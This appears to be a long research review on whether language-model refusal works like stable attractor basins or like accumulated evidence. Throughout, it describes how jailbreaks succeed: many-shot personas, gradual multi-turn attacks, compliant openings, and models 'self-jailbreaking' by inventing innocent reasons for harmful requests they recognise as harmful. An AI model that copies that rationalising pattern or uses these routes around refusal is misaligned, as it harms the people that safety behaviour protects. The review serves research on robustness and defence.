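We would expect this if these requests put the model close to a boundary, so that a slight difference in wording decides which side it ends up on. A simpler explanation is that the distilled models may have learned that traces with certain openings tend to end in refusal, and then completed the pattern. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited such associations from their teacher.

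### Commitment without a valley

A reasoning trace can commit to an outcome without having fallen into a basin, because any process with two possible outcomes commits eventually. If two people settle an argument by the best of eleven coin tosses and the first five land heads, resampling the remaining tosses gives heads the win 98% of the time. After the last toss the outcome is certain, even though earlier heads never made later ones more likely.

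In general, with or without basins, the average of $q$ after the next sentence equals its current value, because $q$ already accounts for every sentence that might come next. $q$ therefore rises and falls with no overall trend until it reaches 0 or 1, or comes close.

A basin differs from a series of coin tosses in how $q$ responds to a disturbance. If someone turns two of the five heads into tails, the chance that heads wins falls from 98% to 66%, because nothing in the later tosses compensates for the change. In a deep refusal basin, a sentence that leans towards compliance would change the text and the activations but barely change $q$, because the model would usually recover. A stronger sentence that carried the trace over the boundary would move $q$ close to 1. To test this, researchers would have to insert sentences of graded strength into traces heading for refusal and resample after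 each one.

They would also need more than ten continuations per cut, because all ten can be refusals even when the outcome is still fairly open. If the true chance of compliance were 26%, this would happen about one time in twenty.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, extended the resampling idea to describe a trace more completely. They ran sixteen open models on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions, cut each trace every 16 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They recorded the probability of every possible answer as the reasoning progressed, which let them count how often the leading answer changed and how often the model returned to an answer it had abandoned. They defined the commitment point as the earliest cut from which one answer's probability stays at 0.8 or above until the end.

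They also measured whether a trace changed gradually or in jumps. If $J_k$ is the amount of probability that moves between one cut and the next, and there are $K$ such steps, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k J_k\right)^2}{K \sum_k J_k^2}$$

equals 1 when every step moves the same amount, and $1/K$ when one step does all the moving. A single jump in a trace of 20 steps would score 0.05.

The traces followed no single pattern. Differences between traces from the same model on the same benchmark accounted for about 64% of the variance in the commitment point and 53% of the variance in this measure of jumpiness. Some of this variation must come from the questions, since each trace answered a different one. Models tuned to follow instructions committed earlier and changed their leading answer less often than the untuned versions. More random sampling delayed commitment, as expected in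 a landscape with valleys, but extra noise could easily cause the same delay without them.

Sampling noise pushes the measured commitment point later. With 16 samples, an answer whose true probability stays at 0.85 will appear to fall below 0.8 at about one cut in five. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did not study refusal, but their measures would work well for it. If the only outcomes are refusal and compliance, a trace that crossed from refusal to compliance, then returned to refusal and stayed there, would count as two switches and one return.

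### Refusal signals at the two ends of the reasoning

Resampling shows when the outcome becomes predictable, but not what the activations are doing. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations at one token whether the model will refuse. It was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token of the models' reasoning in response to harmful requests.

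In several models with weak safety training, the probe's score rose early and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning and introduces the answer. Models with stronger safety training, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

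If the high score means that the model is in a refusal basin, then the model stays there through hundreds of varied sentences and leaves within a few tokens that are the same in every trace. Random jolts would not keep occurring at the same point. The exit looks more like a change in the landscape, where the closing tokens switch the model from reasoning to answering and a different pattern takes over.

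The high score may reflect a harmful request rather than a coming refusal, because in the probe's training data all the refusals were responses to harmful requests and all the normal answers came from ordinary chat. The resampling results also suggest this. Yin and colleagues report the late drop in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Yamaguchi and colleagues often found the outcome fixed after one sentence. If the first sentence already fixes the outcome as compliance but the probe's score stays high until the end of the trace, the score isn't tracking the outcome. This is only a suspicion, since the two groups used different requests, but researchers could check it by resampling from the middle of traces where the probe's score is high.

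A different measure puts the drop at the start of generation. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They found directions associated with refusal in each chat model and measured how strongly both models' activations pointed along them. The two models had fairly similar signals while reading a harmful request, but at the first token they generated, the reasoning model's signal fell well below the chat model's. Across the three pairs, the gap widened by 189%, 20% and 100% of the average signal strength.

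Part of this gap is expected, because a chat model's first token may already begin a refusal, while a reasoning model's first token only begins its reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models' responses opened with an affirmative word such as "Okay", even when the models eventually refused. The drop therefore can't determine the outcome by itself.

The first token still has a large influence. Forcing the model to begin with a single safety-related word reduced the rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. But the forced word stays in the context for the whole trace, so this result doesn't clearly show that a brief intervention has a lasting effect.

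They also trained an artificial token to occupy that first position. In the larger of the two models, the token reduced unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 37% to 2%, but it reduced unsafe answers to a set of jailbreak prompts only from 51% to 23%. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. If so, a jailbreak changes where the reasoning starts more than it diverts the reasoning partway through.

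### Switches without an attacker

Some models recognise that a request is harmful and then comply, even when the prompt contains no jailbreak. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models that developers had trained further on harmless maths, science or coding problems to improve their reasoning. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests before this training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

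The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In many traces, the model noted that the request was illegal or dangerous, then invented an innocent reason for it and complied. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking and attribute 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers to it, depending on the model.

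They tested the effect of individual sentences in 102 traces from one model. Whenever a self-jailbreaking sentence appeared, they had the model rewrite it until another model no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking. They then compared how the original and rewritten sentences changed the activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
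|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

The earlier text was the same in both versions, so the sentence itself caused the shift. When the researchers steered the activations back towards perceived harm just after such a sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. These results show two of the elements of a state push: a model-written sentence moves the activations one way, and moving them back changes the outcome. The comparison in the table doesn't cover the two versions' final answers, so it can't show how often one sentence was enough to change the outcome.

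In the trace that Yong and Bach describe in most detail, the model alternated between doubts and excuses over about 25 sentences, and the two measures moved back and forth before ending on the side of compliance. This looks more like the line attractor in the sentiment networks, where each word shifted a running total, than a single jump between basins.

The researchers also retrained the model with as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning mixed in, after which it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but such sentences no longer led the model to comply. This could mean that training had deepened a refusal basin, or simply that it had raised the model's threshold for complying.

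Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same sequence on 2,000 prompts from a collection that includes jailbreaks. They attribute nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed to this sequence, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the rest occurred because the model failed to notice the harm. Some of the prompts were adversarial, so this is weaker evidence that the switch can happen without an attacker.

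Their breakdown of the cases also complicates the picture of two valleys. In each of five models, more than 55% of self-jailbreaks involved the model deciding that it could answer as long as it added a warning. It still treated the request as risky while complying. Recognising harm and complying are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, and a researcher who tracks only one of them may wrongly infer a switch or miss a real one.

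### Sensitive wording, stable outcomes

Stable regimes might seem impossible if small disturbances keep growing. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in the reasoning of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference $\delta$ between two starting states grows on average as

$$\lVert\delta(t)\rVert \approx \lVert\delta(0)\rVert\, e^{\lambda t},$$

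where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. The researchers slightly altered the vectors that represented the prompt and had the model always choose the most likely token, so that any difference between two runs came from the alteration.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced identical text, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, which became part of their contexts, and they quickly separated. Because the difference grew in jumps, an exponential curve fit it poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable overall value of $\lambda$. They describe the motion as chaotic in a broader sense, since it is sensitive to small changes but stays within bounds.

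How abrupt the separation looks depends on how it is measured. The same kind of divergence was much smoother in a comparison of whole sentences by meaning, which used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector. A switch that looks sudden at the level of tokens may therefore look gradual at the level of sentences.

The altered prompt also had to stay within reach of the model's attention long enough to change the generated text. When the researchers limited how far back attention could reach, runs with an intermediate limit never diverged. The altered prompt dropped out of reach while the two texts were still identical, so from then on the model had the same input in both runs. With a longer limit, the runs diverged after a delay.

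Jaca and colleagues also report that traces stayed in one region of activation space for long periods before moving abruptly to another, often when the text changed topic. They call these regions semantic basins, but they did not test whether a trace returns to such a region after a perturbation. The term therefore describes where the traces stayed without explaining why.

Sensitivity of this kind is compatible with basins, even in the strict sense. Consider the rule

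$$x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t\,(1 - |x_t|),$$

starting anywhere between −1 and 1 except 0. Let a negative $x$ stand for refusing and a positive $x$ for complying. The term in brackets is always positive, so $x$ never changes sign by itself. Its size, however, varies chaotically, and two starting values that differ by a millionth will usually have nothing in common after about 30 steps except their sign. There are two basins, with the boundary at 0 and chaotic motion inside each. Once the system has settled, the size of $x$ stays between about 0.095 and 0.975. A push towards zero of less than 0.095 can therefore never change the outcome, while a push of 0.3 can do so only when $x$ happens to be close enough to the boundary.

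For a language model, the exact wording would correspond to the size of $x$, and refusing or complying to its sign. Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of this combination. For some requests, most often with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all five reasoning traces and every answer led to refusal, even though the sampled wording varied. On the requests they selected for resampling, the outcome also depended on the wording, sometimes from the first sentence. Both results fit a model with two basins, if some requests start the model far from the boundary and others start it nearby. They fit a running total with a cut-off equally well, because a total far from the cut-off is also hard to reverse.

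## Could a model flip abruptly without having basins?

A model could switch abruptly without having basins if it added up evidence and changed its behavior once the total passed a threshold. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into the main alternative to the basin account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe a language model as if it used Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, to update the probability of a concept, such as a personality it might be playing. Training sets the starting probability, and the text in the context adds evidence for or against the concept. They call this probability a belief, but it is only a number they estimate from the model's answers.

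### Adding up evidence

Bayes's rule is easiest to use with log-odds. The odds of a concept are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.95 to about 2.9, and 0.05 to about −2.9. In these units, updating a belief means adding the new evidence to the earlier total.

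For a context that contains $N$ examples of the concept, the log-odds $L$ and the probability $P$ are

$$L = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, before the model has read any examples. The second term is the evidence from the examples, where $\gamma$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks. The last term is the effect of steering with strength $m$. It shifts the total by the same amount whatever the context contains, so steering acts like a change in the prior.

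Suppose the prior log-odds are −6.9, which is a probability of about 0.1%, and the evidence equals the square root of $N$.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 10 | −3.7 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 25 | −1.9 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 48 | 0.0 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The evidence grows smoothly, and more slowly with every example, yet the behaviour goes from rare to almost certain between 25 and 100 examples. Steering worth +2 moves the halfway point from 48 examples to 24. A single message carrying 6 units of evidence could produce a much sharper switch than the table shows, taking the probability from 5% to 95% at once.

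Nothing in the formula pulls the state back. If someone stops after 49 examples, the probability stays at 0.52 until the context changes. In the two-valley equation, a ball that close to the ridge would soon roll into one valley or the other.

### How good is the fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model was asked whether it would say each one, yes or no. Before the question, the researchers placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in line with the persona. The first three personas had already appeared in research on many-shot jailbreaking, where a prompt with very many examples overcomes a model's refusals.

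They fitted the four constants to the average answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each time leaving out some steering strengths and predicting the results for those. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed to reach the halfway point, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for a task without personas, in which the model had to learn from examples that the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news had swapped meanings.

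This fit is much closer than any the basin account has produced. But the researchers held out steering strengths rather than whole personas, so the test shows that the curve has the right shape, not that anyone could predict it for a new concept. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, and very strong steering broke the pattern. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

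An S-shaped curve doesn't rule out basins either. Suppose noise makes the ball hop between two valleys many times, and someone tilts the landscape slightly to the right. The log-odds of finding the ball in the right-hand valley then rise roughly in proportion to the tilt, as the belief formula requires. Average behaviour under a fixed input can therefore look the same in both accounts. The accounts differ in what happens when the input changes and then changes back, which these experiments did not test. The model's own writing also had no chance to affect the result, because the experiments measured a one-word answer after a context the researchers wrote.

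### What would separate the two accounts

If the total in the belief account depends only on the text the model is given, the two accounts predict different results in three experiments.

| Experiment | Two basins | A total of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a weak contrary sentence and leave it in the text | The behaviour shifts, then returns | The behaviour stays shifted until other evidence outweighs the sentence |
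| Cause a switch, then remove the cause | The switched behaviour persists | The behaviour goes back to whatever the remaining text supports |
| Increase the pressure gradually, then reduce it | The switch back happens at a lower pressure than the switch in | Both switches happen at the same pressure |

In the worked example, the model crosses the halfway point at 48 examples whether they are added or deleted one at a time. The two-valley equation, by contrast, switched at 0.385 on the way up and at −0.385 on the way down.

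Two clusters of outcomes don't help us choose between the accounts, because an S-shaped curve alone bunches values near 0 and 1, as with Carson and Reisizadeh's belief scores.

Brief steering is also a poor test of whether a state returns to an attractor. When the steering stops, the belief formula loses its last term and the total falls back to the value the text supports, which looks like recovery towards an attractor. Steering strong enough to change the behaviour is more informative, because the accounts differ on what should happen after it ends.

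### Levelling off is not the same as being pulled back

Conversations are one place to look for a restoring force. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to keep to a goal over many turns, such as playing a customer who wants to change a flight. At each turn they measured the model's divergence $D_t$ from GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and a reminder of the original goal. (The measure compares the two models' next-token probabilities and is zero if those probabilities are identical.) The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, rather than continuing to grow.

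To explain this, they fitted the change at each turn to the current value:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

The researchers interpreted a negative $b$ as a restoring force and $-a/b$ as the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equilibrium was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when they restated the goal during the conversation.

However, a negative slope can arise without a restoring force. If you rolled a die at every turn, the roll after a six would be lower by 2.5 on average, and the roll after a one would be higher by 2.5. The same regression would give a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 3.5, although no roll affects the next. If a model's divergence depends mainly on the latest message, with some noise, it will produce a negative slope for the same reason. The levelling off is real and counts against the idea that drift must keep growing. To show attraction, researchers would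 have to disturb some conversations, leave matching ones alone, and find that the gap between them shrinks over several turns.

### How much does the past matter in a conversation?

A more detailed study of drift suggests that the latest message matters a great deal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in activation space that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and also as themselves. For each role, they averaged the activations over its answers. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus the average over the roles it had fully taken on.

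Position along this axis has some connection with jailbreaks. Prompts that gave the model a persona likely to comply produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, and the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Lu and colleagues also used this axis to build a defence called activation capping.

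They then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, running 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed in their usual range when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

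Lu and colleagues examined whether a model that slides steadily across a conversation starts each turn where the last one stopped. They conclude that its position depends most strongly on the latest user message rather than on where the model was before. They converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

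If this is right, the model has little memory of its own position, and it slides because the users' messages become steadily more emotional or philosophical. A practical question about code should then bring it straight back, whereas a model in a basin would stay where it was.

The regression doesn't quite establish this, because it never used the previous position as a predictor. Suppose the position depended only on the latest message plus noise, and each message were unrelated to the one before. The message would then explain about half as much of the change as of the position, or 27% to 39%, because the change also depends on the previous turn. The measured figure is only 10%. But people tend to stay on a topic, and if the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, a model with no memory would give roughly that figure. A model with a strong memory might too, if the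 simulated user kept responding to what the model had just written, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's messages depend on the conversation. Sending the same message after many different conversations would separate the two possibilities.

Their experiment on harmful requests leaves the same question open. The model first answered an ordinary question in some role, and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role instruction was still in the context for the second answer, so it could have affected both answers directly. The role also mattered beyond its distance from the assistant, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at about the same distance.

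Fifteen turns may also be too few to show some kinds of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some of the 23 models it covered. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift. That might be a sign of real persistence, but a summary can easily preserve whatever caused the drift.

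### Taking the cause away

The clearest test of persistence compares retracting a claim with deleting it from the conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) asked seven open models multiple-choice questions while a user argued for a particular wrong answer, first tentatively and then insistently. The user then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman measured how much more probable the wrong answer remained than in a conversation without this pressure, and called the difference the hysteresis gap.

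By a strict standard, only two of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal after the user admitted the mistake, two after an ordinary request to reset, and three when the model had to check its own answer. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored 11, and deleting the history restored all 14. In five combinations with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure in stages while keeping the final request to reset.

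| Pressure left in the context | Average gap in probability |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.462 |
| All but the strongest turn | 0.408 |
| Only the weakest turn | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

This pattern fits well with the model adding up the evidence in its context. Each remaining turn contributes something, a retraction is too weak to cancel the rest, and the effect disappears once the turns that caused it are deleted. Strong opposing evidence also worked while the pressure was still in the context. When the researcher added a trusted reference that contained the right answer, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%.

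The name "hysteresis gap" is a little misleading, since a conversation containing a retracted claim is a different input from one without it. The gap disappeared when the earlier turns were neutral, so length alone did not explain it. Simply mentioning the wrong answer produced a gap of 0.05 to 0.17, compared with 0.30 when a user argued for it.

The deletion test doesn't rule out the basin account, because deleting the history removed both the user's claims and the model's own answers under pressure. Shnaidman notes that the experiments can't show which of them caused the effect. Someone could test this by deleting the user's claims and keeping the model's wrong answers. If the model continued to give the wrong answer, its own text would be sustaining the error.

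*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* found a similar dependence on what stays in memory when a model reads its own output. The study ran GPT-4o-mini in a loop for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the passage had usually dropped out before the end. Even with 400 inserted tokens, only about 36% of these runs moved to a different kind of text and were still away from the original kind at the last step. When the loop kept its full history, this figure reached about 50% at 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500.

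So the effect of a push lasted mainly when the inserted text was still in the model's context. The 36% is hard to interpret, because pairs of runs with no inserted text ended in different groups about 35% of the time through sampling alone. The two figures measure slightly different things, but any claim that the effect persists has to account for this background rate.

Restoring an earlier instruction can also leave other changes to the context in place. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered questions under an altered description of itself while accumulating 50 items of memory. After the original description was restored, the model's answers still differed from its original ones almost as much as they had under the altered description. The paper offers two explanations: the memories may have preserved the change, or the wording of the answers may vary so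 much that almost any change to the context produces a large difference. A fair test would restore the description and the memories separately, and score the behavior shown in the answers instead of their wording.

### Jailbreaks that never seem to leave the safe region

Some jailbreaks don't look like a move from one region to another. In a gradual multi-turn attack, the attacker works up to a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks especially dangerous by itself. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines five successful attacks of this type on two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of which had extra training designed to interrupt harmful output.

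The researchers kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. They then used a classifier, which they had trained on ordinary single requests, to label each token of the answer as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on new single requests. With only the last exchange in the context, it usually labelled many of the answer's tokens harmful. Adding the previous turn generally reduced the share of tokens labelled harmful sharply, and adding more turns tended to reduce it further. The share rose considerably when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content.

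Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeds because the model's activations stay in a benign region throughout, so nothing triggers a refusal. If so, the model never crosses from a refusing basin into a complying one. The earlier turns change how it processes the same words, as we would expect if they added evidence that the conversation is harmless. A defender of the basin account could reply that the model starts in the complying basin and the attack keeps it there, but that is different from claiming that the attack pushes the model over a ridge into that basin.

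The researchers also tested whether it mattered who wrote the earlier text. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference to the classifier's results, so attributing the replies to the model had no special effect in these conversations. Hiding the replies increased the share of harmful labels in some cases but had a much smaller effect in others, so their content sometimes helped to keep the activations benign.

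The evidence is limited to one type of attack and five conversations. The classifier may also have detected some difference between long conversations and single requests, rather than harmfulness. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports a different pattern in the jailbreaks it studied, where activations often started in the benign region at the end of the prompt and then drifted towards a harmful region as the model wrote. This could be a slow crossing between basins, or it could happen because activations partly reflect the text being produced, which becomes more recognisably harmful as the answer goes on. The paper's curves are also averages over many attacks, so sudden jumps at different times would look like a gradual drift.

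### When the text holds the regime

Defenders of the basin account have a good reply to much of this evidence. When a model reads its own output, the text is its state, so researchers who delete text remove part of that state. If the behaviour then returns to normal, that doesn't show there was no basin, because the deletion itself could have moved the model out of one.

A harmless experiment shows how text can keep a switch going. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered one model to switch from English to Chinese and another to multiply numbers when asked to add them, then stopped the steering while the models were still writing. The language switch persisted in 83% to 100% of cases, but the arithmetic switch persisted in only 8% to 33%.

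To find out why, Liu gave the first model an opening in Chinese without any steering. It continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts, but for none of them after a normal opening. The Chinese text was enough to maintain the switch, so no internal state had to outlast the steering. A compliant opening to an answer may work in a similar way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) includes a comparison with a model that had no safety training, which suggests that the opening's effect comes largely from ordinary text continuation.

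Liu attributes the persistence to momentum in the context and rejects the idea that the model has two stable internal states. That rejection seems right for the activations. But with the same prompt and no steering, the same model wrote in one language or the other depending on what had happened earlier. If the state is the text, the basin account predicts this persistence.

Liu also found that the switch took longer to appear as the steering got weaker, from one token to 96 near the weakest level that still worked. Liu suggests that this indicates a continuous change rather than a hysteretic one, but the delay is consistent with both. The two-valley equation, which is hysteretic, also produces a long delay when the input is just above 0.385, because the system moves very slowly past where the left valley used to be.

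The belief formula itself can produce basins once the model's own sentences count as evidence. Let $L$ be the log-odds that the next sentence complies. Suppose the prompt contributes $h$, and each of the last $W$ sentences adds $g$ if it complied and subtracts $g$ if it refused. On average, the number of complying sentences minus the number of refusing ones is $W\tanh(L/2)$, so a regime can sustain itself if

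$$L = h + gW\tanh(L/2).$$

With a window of 20 sentences, a neutral prompt ($h = 0$) and a contribution of 0.05 per sentence, the only solution is $L = 0$, and the model returns to being undecided after any push. If each sentence contributes 0.2 instead, there are three solutions. At $L = 3.83$ the model complies in 98% of its sentences, and at $L = -3.83$ it refuses in 98%. Both are stable, and the solution at zero is the boundary between them. Because sampling is random, the model can eventually leave either stable state, so both are metastable rather than permanent.

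The switching also shows hysteresis. With a contribution of 0.2 per sentence, a refusing model switches when the prompt's evidence rises above about 1.07, and switches back only when the evidence falls below about −1.07. If the model's own sentences contributed nothing, both switches would happen at zero. Two valleys exist whenever $gW$ is greater than 2.

Bayesian updating and basins are therefore compatible. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted describes how a given text determines the next answer, and basins may appear when those answers become part of the text. The difference between Liu's two switches fits this account, since a Chinese sentence is strong evidence that the next one will be Chinese, while one multiplied sum is probably much weaker evidence about the next.

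If this reply is right, a jailbreak basin would belong to the growing answer, so a jailbreak would have to get the model to write enough compliant text for that text, rather than the prompt, to determine what comes next. Removing the prompt before that point should restore refusal, but removing it afterwards should leave the behaviour unchanged. For refusals, the missing measurement is $g$, the amount by which one refusing or complying sentence changes the odds for the next. Researchers could estimate $g$ by resampling after individual sentences, provided they first separate each sentence's effect from that of the prompt that helped produce it.

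## What would basins imply for robustness?

Even if refusal has a basin, either in a model's activations or in the text it is writing, we still wouldn't know how hard the model is to jailbreak. The model could return quickly to refusal after a small disturbance, but a slightly larger one might push it out of the basin. The disturbance needed may also be much smaller in one direction than in others.

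### Three measures that can disagree

The eigenvalues from a fixed-point search measure how fast very small disturbances die away. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2016) instead measures the distance from the attractor to the nearest point on the basin boundary. It compares this distance to the rating of a bulletproof vest, which is the strongest hit the vest is guaranteed to withstand. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) introduced basin stability, the share of random disturbances, including large ones, from which the system returns to the attractor.

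Menck and colleagues show how these measures can come apart, using a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain, so the forest can regrow only if enough of it is left. If $C$ is the share of the land under forest, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -xC & \text{if } C < C_{\text{crit}} \end{cases}$$

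where $r$ is the growth rate and $x$ the death rate. With $r = 1$ and $x = 0.2$, the forest settles at 80% cover. A drier climate raises the critical cover $C_{\text{crit}}$ but leaves the equation near 80% unchanged.

| Critical cover | Decay rate of small disturbances | Loss of cover that reaches the boundary | Share of random starting covers that return to forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 60 points | 80% |
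| 70% | 0.8 | 10 points | 30% |

A forest can recover from small disturbances equally fast in a wet climate and a dry one, but in the dry one a moderate fire could turn it into savanna. A developer who slightly reworded harmful requests and found that the model always went back to refusing could likewise overestimate its robustness. The test would show that the model recovers from small changes, but not how large a change would push it out of the refusal basin.

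Basin stability is easy to estimate by starting the system from many random states and measuring the fraction that return. With 500 trials the standard error is below 0.023, however many dimensions the system has. But the result depends on which disturbances the researcher chooses, and a high average can hide a direction in which a small push is enough to leave the basin. Klinshov and colleagues studied a pendulum equation that also describes a generator on a power grid. When the driving force was strong enough, the nearest basin boundary lay in the backward direction, even though the system survived random backward pushes more often than forward ones.

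The shape of the boundary also matters. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) finds that the estimate still works for fractal boundaries, which have detail at every scale, but can become unreliable for riddled basins, which are full of holes that belong to another basin. Every point in a riddled basin is arbitrarily close to a hole, even if random pushes rarely land in one. Riddled basins are worth checking for in language models because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to almost no compliance or almost complete compliance.

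Basin stability also does not account for what a system does before it returns to its attractor. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposes counting only the disturbances from which a system returns soon enough, or without passing through forbidden states. Language models require this stricter count, because the ordinary one would treat a model as having recovered even if it wrote a page of harmful instructions before going back to refusing.

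### A close boundary that noise rarely finds

In a state with thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be very close and still be almost impossible to reach by accident. The residual stream at one token position of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The squares of the components of a random push of length 1 add up to 1, so the component in any one direction, including the direction toward a given boundary, is typically about 1/64. Almost all of the push therefore brings the state no closer to that boundary.

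Suppose that boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from a refusing state.

| Length of push | Aimed at the boundary | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | crosses | practically never crosses |
| 10 | crosses | crosses less than once in 10 billion tries |
| 20 | crosses | crosses about once in 1,500 tries |
| 64 | crosses | crosses about once in 6 tries |

A state with many boundaries around it would be easier to dislodge at random, but the gap would remain large. Klinshov and colleagues derive a rule for pushes of size $q$ just above the distance $\sigma$ to the nearest boundary. In $N$ dimensions, the share of random pushes that cross is roughly proportional to

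$$(q - \sigma)^{(N-1)/2}.$$

In three dimensions the exponent is 1, so doubling the excess doubles the share. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is about 2,000, so the share stays close to zero until the push is well past the threshold.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. The researchers changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, which is almost invisible to a person. On one set of questions, a model called LVR answered 72% correctly with the original images and 64% correctly under every one of 50 random changes, but only 0.3% correctly after changes designed with access to the model's internals. The researchers changed the input rather than the activations, so the result doesn't measure a basin, but it shows that a test with random noise can be a poor guide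 to how a model will handle a designed attack.

The same caution applies to the plateaus in GPT-2, which Heimersheim and Mendel measured by rotating activations towards random directions. A plateau that extends for 40 degrees in a typical direction could be much narrower in a few others.

### What text can reach

An attacker who can only write prompts can't move the model's state in arbitrary directions in activation space, so the distance to the nearest boundary is a worst case. Any prompt that crosses the boundary has to move the state at least that far, but there may be no prompt that moves it along the shortest path.

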